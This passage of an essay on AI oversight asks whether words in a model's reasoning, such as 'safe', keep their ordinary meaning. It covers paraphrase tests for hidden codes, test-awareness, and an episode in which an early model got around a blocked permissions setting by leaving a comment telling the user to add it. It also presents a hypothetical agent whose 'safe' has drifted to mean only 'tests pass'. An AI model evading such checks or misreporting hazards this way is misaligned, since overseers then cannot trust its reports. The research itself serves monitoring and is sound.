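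The parallel is closer when a description concerns the model's own reasoning, because we can't tell from the text whether such a claim is true. According to Anthropic, the descriptions for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. The same was true for less than 1% of the ordinary conversations examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked this in other ways. Such descriptions tended to become rarer when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, or altered Opus's internal state to make it less aware of being tested.

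Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which registers only that a prompt looks artificial would respond to all these changes in the same way. The describer's sentence "this is a safety evaluation" could then mean either that Opus believes someone is testing it or that the prompt is written like a test. Both readings fit the evidence so far, but they aren't rivals in Quine's sense, because they make different predictions. If a question looks like an exam but Opus has good evidence that it comes from a real customer, a belief about being tested should weaken, while a state that registers only the prompt's style should not change.

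## How can an overseer test what a word means in a model's text?

Researchers can investigate whether Opus believes someone is testing it or only registers a prompt's style by looking for cases where the two would lead to different behaviour. An overseer can test what the word "safe" means in a chain of thought in the same way, but she first has to decide what would count as the model meaning the same thing by it as a person does.

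### When do two messages mean the same?

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, needed a test of meaning because they wanted to translate the lists of numbers that small networks send each other while cooperating in games. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. No bilingual texts exist for such a language, so they counted two messages as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

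Write x_a for the speaker's situation, x_b for what the listener can see, and z for the message. The listener's belief on receiving z is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

She can calculate this from how common each situation is and how often the speaker sends z in it. The difference between two messages z and z′ is then

q(z, z′) = average of D( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) )

Here D is the KL divergence, which Sullivan and Koller also used to measure drift. The average is over the situations in which speakers are likely to use the two messages. A score of 0 means that the two messages always lead to the same beliefs.

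Suppose the overseer can see that an edit passes its tests, and wants to know whether it contains a hazard. A careful engineer writes "safe" about every harmless edit and, by oversight, about one hazardous edit in 20. The coding agent, after its further training, writes "safe" about all edits that pass. As before, 2 in 100 such edits are hazardous in the payment software and 30 in 100 in the older program:

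| | Payment software | Older program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hazard before she reads anything | 2% | 30% |
| Chance of a hazard if the engineer writes "safe" | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Chance of a hazard if the agent writes "safe" | 2% | 30% |
| Score q for reading the agent's "safe" as the engineer's | 0.041 | 0.563 |

The overseer learns nothing from the agent's word "safe", because she already knew that the tests had passed. Misreading the word matters far more in the older program, where hazards are common.

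Andreas and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm a translation can do. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the score is at most D, and the listener always chooses the best action given her beliefs. Relying on the translation then lowers her average reward by at most √(2D), compared with knowing the speaker's language. For the payment software, this limit is about 0.29. For the older program it is 1.06, which offers no protection, since she can't lose more than 1 anyway.

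Andreas and colleagues considered comparing what listeners do instead of what they believe. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The listener must pull the lever, marked "large" or "small", that matches the shape's size. The best way to get her to pull the right lever for a hexagon is to translate "hexagon" as "few", which makes her wrongly believe that the shape has few sides. They chose to compare beliefs because they wanted to help people understand how a system works, which semantic access also requires.

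The score depends on which situations the overseer distinguishes. If she didn't separate hazardous edits from harmless ones, the score would be 0 for both programs. She may also need to count the agent's internal states as part of the situation, which for the networks covered only what each of them observed. And she has to test the agent to find out how often it writes "safe" about hazardous edits.

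### Rewording the reasoning

A model could in principle make use of its text in ways that have nothing to do with what the sentences mean. For example, a bulleted list might stand for one intermediate result and a numbered list for another. Rewording the text should destroy such a code and leave the ordinary meaning intact. At Anthropic, Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested this in four steps:

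1. Collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to right answers in maths.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them in a standard style.
3. Train one copy of the pretrained-only Claude 3.7 Sonnet to imitate the originals, and another copy to imitate the paraphrases.
4. Compare how well the two copies solve problems from MATH, a widely used test.

The two copies did about equally well. Roger also trained one version of a weaker model to answer without reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and both did poorly. So the reasoning did more than give the model extra rounds of computation.

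In a later discussion, Roger estimated how much a hidden code could have contributed. If paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any such code, the code contributed at most five times the gap between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. A gap of 5 points in some future model would be much more worrying, because by the same calculation a hidden code could contribute up to 25 points, around half the benefit of reasoning.

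Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 maths transcripts from a version saved late in outcome-based training. Again the two copies performed similarly. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning in maths, though the model may still leave out things a monitor needs.

These results are good evidence against codes in punctuation, layout or the choice between synonyms, at least in maths, but much weaker evidence that each word has kept its ordinary use. Suppose we put the coding agent's reasoning through the same four steps. The agent writes "the change is safe" wherever the tests have passed, and the paraphraser would change this to "the edit is harmless" every time. The new copy would learn to write "harmless" in exactly those cases, and it would pass as many tests as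 the copy that learned to write "safe".

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that paraphrasing wouldn't reveal that a model secretly uses "good" to mean "bad". They think a model is unlikely to stumble on a very sophisticated reinterpretation of English. That is plausible if every word has to change to fit the others, but a reward for passing tests was enough to change the meaning of "safe" on its own.

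When rewording does hurt performance, the cause may be a loss of ordinary meaning rather than the loss of a hidden code. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open models partway through their reasoning, altered the text and let them continue. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of six other alterations, which included adding random characters and false statements. The paraphraser tended to remove expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". About 15% of sentences normally expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text, and the models then continued in the same confident style. In seven of the nine, the reasoning also became shorter. Accuracy probably fell because the paraphrased text no longer showed how unsure the writer was.

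Even a change of format can lower a model's accuracy. When Roger asked Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks without rewording them, its accuracy on MATH fell by 7%.

A paraphraser can also make a problem easier. In an example from *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), a model rewording maths questions did the subtraction itself, changing "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" to "the remaining 3". If a paraphraser does this to a model's reasoning, the model may get the right answer even though the paraphrase removed something it had relied on.

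### Does the content of the reasoning matter?

Rewording keeps the content of the reasoning, so it can't show whether the content is of any use. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, investigated this with small networks that learned to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In most of the training examples, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored the maze came before the right path. Every line of such a record has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether the record is valid for that maze. For some networks, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with a record of searching a different one. They trained each network on 500,000 mazes and tested it on new mazes of the same kind:

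| Training examples | Mazes solved | Valid records among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | none written |
| Correct record, then path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's record, then path | 83.3% | 0% |

The networks trained on shuffled records did slightly better than those trained on correct ones, although the records they produced were never valid. In another comparison, on unfamiliar, cave-like mazes, the network trained on correct records solved 62.1% and the one trained on shuffled records solved 95.4%. Outcome-based training didn't reliably make correct records more common. It raised one network's success on familiar mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid records among its solved mazes fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

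Someone who read a record from a shuffled network would think the network had searched a maze that wasn't there. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes *reasoning tokens*, which carry information from one round of computation to the next, from *reasoning text*, which is the same tokens read as English. The maze records helped the network as reasoning tokens, even though they were false when read as English.

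The maze experiments show that a text can look like a solution and help a network find one while describing something else. They don't show that the reasoning of today's language models is equally irrelevant to their answers. Valmeekam and colleagues deliberately taught their networks to write irrelevant records, and most of the networks had never learned any human language, though the results were largely similar when they fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model with eight billion adjustable numbers. Language models also learn well from reasoning that leads to wrong answers, but *Shape of Thought* suggests that this is partly because much of that reasoning is right and partly because it is closer to how the models already write.

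We can also corrupt the reasoning of a model that has finished training. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a false mathematical statement, the models nearly always still reached the right answer. In examples from one model, it wrote "Wait" and corrected the error. A model that ignored its reasoning would get the same score as one that understood it well enough to reject the mistake, so an overseer has to read what the model writes next.

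Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine several such tests. They measure the probability p that a model gives its answer after its original reasoning, and the probability p′ that it gives the same answer without any reasoning. They then calculate

necessity = (ln p − ln p′) / −(ln p + ln p′)

If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, necessity is about 0.91. If the two are equal, it is 0. They make similar comparisons after rewording the reasoning and after replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated task. The three results together should distinguish different faults:

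| Kind of reasoning | Without reasoning | After rewording | With unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | answer less likely | little change | answer less likely |
| Written in a hidden code | answer less likely | answer less likely | answer less likely |
| Useful only as extra rounds of computation | answer less likely | little change | little change |
| Written to justify an answer already chosen | little change | hard to predict | hard to predict |

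Researchers tested the measures by training versions of Olmo, an open model, to have each fault. The measures generally identified the right fault on three kinds of puzzle, although some signals were slow to appear and others faded as training went on.

The coding agent would probably score well on all three measures. It needs its reasoning to find an edit that passes the tests, it can still find one when that reasoning is paraphrased, and reasoning about another task would not help it. These measures test whether a whole text helps the model reach its answer, and the agent could change how it uses "safe" without affecting that.

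### Changing one word

A more direct test is to change a single word and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the word's ordinary meaning implies. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, did this with 50 programming problems and six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made small changes to each problem, such as replacing "max" with "min", and ran the models' programs on the tests for the *original* problem. In this part of the study, 46% of the programs still passed, probably because the models had ignored the change.

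In other cases, they replaced an everyday word with a technical one. One problem asked how many segments a text contains, where a segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. When they changed "characters" to "phonemes", which are units of sound, the models wrote the same program as before, but their explanations often changed a good deal. More than half of the explanations that had changed noticeably still came with a program that passed the original tests. A model can therefore repeat a word in its explanation without the word affecting what the model does.

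A model may ignore a word without misunderstanding it. The name of the function the models had to write often gave away the original task. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral name, the share of programs that still passed fell from 46% to 34%. So some models apparently followed the familiar name instead of the word "min", and we have no reason to think that "min" meant "max" to them.

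A program that fails the original tests may not solve the new problem either. Even before any changes, the models failed 8% to 15% of the problems. To confirm that a model has followed the new word, we also need tests for what the new word asks for. (Today's models may well be more attentive than these six.)

These changes were to the problems that models read, but an overseer is mainly interested in words that a model writes for itself. Von Recum and colleagues tested one such word, "Wait". Early in a model's reasoning about a logic problem, they replaced a step with the opening of some unrelated reasoning. Adding "Wait" after it raised by 20.5 percentage points the share of problems that models still usually solved. After an incorrect step, adding "Wait" raised the share by only 0.9 points, perhaps because the models already recovered well from such errors.

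This is roughly what we would expect if "Wait" led the models to reconsider, as it would a person. But they might only have learned a useful response to that particular string. To tell the difference, we could replace "Wait" with "Hold on" or with an irrelevant word. If the meaning matters, "Hold on" should work about as well as "Wait", and the irrelevant word should not.

### Comparing the text with the model's internal state

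An overseer can also compare what a model writes with what is happening inside it. Anthropic used a *sparse autoencoder* on Claude Mythos Preview, a network that breaks each of the model's activations into many features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

In one episode, an early version of the model tried to add a dangerous permissions setting to a script, and an automatic safety check blocked it. The model wrote that the check was right, but then planned to leave a place for the setting in the script, with a comment telling the user to add it. While it wrote this comment, features that Anthropic had labelled as relating to secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. Someone who read only the comment might have taken it for ordinary documentation.

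Anthropic concluded that the secrecy features showed that the model was getting around a check, but not that it considered this wrong. The features alone might suggest that it knew it was doing wrong and was hiding it, but another model, trained to describe activations in English, described the workaround as legitimate.

The label "secrecy" may therefore suggest too much, as the label "Golden Gate Bridge" did for a feature that other bridges could also activate. A feature can also activate just because the model is reading about a subject, and Anthropic filtered out many such cases.

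Finding a feature also isn't enough to predict what the model will do. Features connected with forbidden actions made those actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where they seemed to make the model more cautious. To learn what a feature does, researchers have to alter it and watch what happens, as they did with the planned rhyme about a rabbit.

### Testing the agent's "safe"

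Suppose the overseer has an ordinary transcript in which the agent makes a harmless edit, the tests pass, and it writes "the change is safe". She doesn't know that its use of the word has shifted. She could make any of the following changes:

| What she changes | What the agent does | Does this expose the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| She rewords "the change is safe" as "the edit will do no harm" | submits the edit as before | no |
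| She replaces its reasoning with reasoning about another task | fails to produce a working edit | no |
| She changes "safe" to "unsafe" in its reasoning | runs the tests again | only if she notices what it checks |
| She adds a line that copies card numbers into a public log, and the tests still pass | writes "safe" | yes |
| She adds an out-of-date test, which fails although the edit is harmless | withholds "safe" | yes |

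An engineer and the agent would both stop if "safe" were changed to "unsafe", so an overseer can't tell from the stop what the agent means by "safe". The agent's next step is more useful, because an engineer would look for a hazard, while the agent only looks for a failed test.

The last two changes work best because they separate passing the tests from being harmless, which usually go together. The overseer should create such cases rather than wait for them to turn up. If only 2% of passing edits in the payment software are hazardous, a random sample of 30 will contain none more than half the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). She can instead make matched pairs of edits that differ in one dangerous line and use them to estimate how often the agent writes "safe" about hazardous edits, the figure she needed for the score q. Ideally, she would take the dangerous lines from the company's past mistakes, because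 the agent might treat an artificial-looking edit as a test and behave more carefully than usual.

If the agent calls the leaking edit safe, it may have missed the leak, it may be lying, or it may use "safe" to mean that the edit passes its tests. The overseer can begin by pointing out the leak. An agent that had missed it should then stop calling the edit safe, while an agent whose use of the word has shifted should keep calling it safe as long as the tests pass.

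If the agent is lying, it must have an internal state that registers the leak. But even if the overseer finds such a state, the agent could be using "safe" to mean only that the edit passed its tests. To distinguish the two cases, she could set up a task in which the agent has nothing to lose by admitting the leak, for instance because someone else has already decided to reject the edit. A lying agent would no longer have a reason to write "safe", but an agent that uses the word to mean the tests passed should still write it.

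### What a passed test supports

Suppose the overseer tests a different agent on 60 leaking edits picked at random from a large collection. The agent doesn't call any of them "safe", but it does use the word for their harmless counterparts. This gives her good evidence that she can read "safe" in its ordinary sense when an edit might leak data in one of the ways the collection covers.

But these results also fit another rule, as with plus and quus. The agent may have learned to withhold "safe" only from edits that expose data, so it might still call an edit "safe" if it charges customers twice. Adding double charges to the test would leave the same doubt about other hazards.

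An overseer who has tested a word in some cases can't be sure it means the same thing in similar ones, because the agent may not group cases as she does. To her, a leak through a log file and a leak through an error message are similar because both expose customers' data. An agent that had learned to be suspicious of log files would treat the two leaks differently. She can test both, but she can't test every pair of cases that seems alike to her.

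Internal evidence can help the overseer decide how far to generalise a result. If the same internal state is active for both kinds of leak, and suppressing it makes the agent call both kinds safe, she has reason to expect the agent to recognise a third kind that activates the same state. This is a better reason than her own sense of which leaks are similar, because it is based on how the agent groups them. But it comes from a limited number of leaks, and the agent might process a very different edit in another way, so she still needs to check the code itself for any edit unlike those she has tested.
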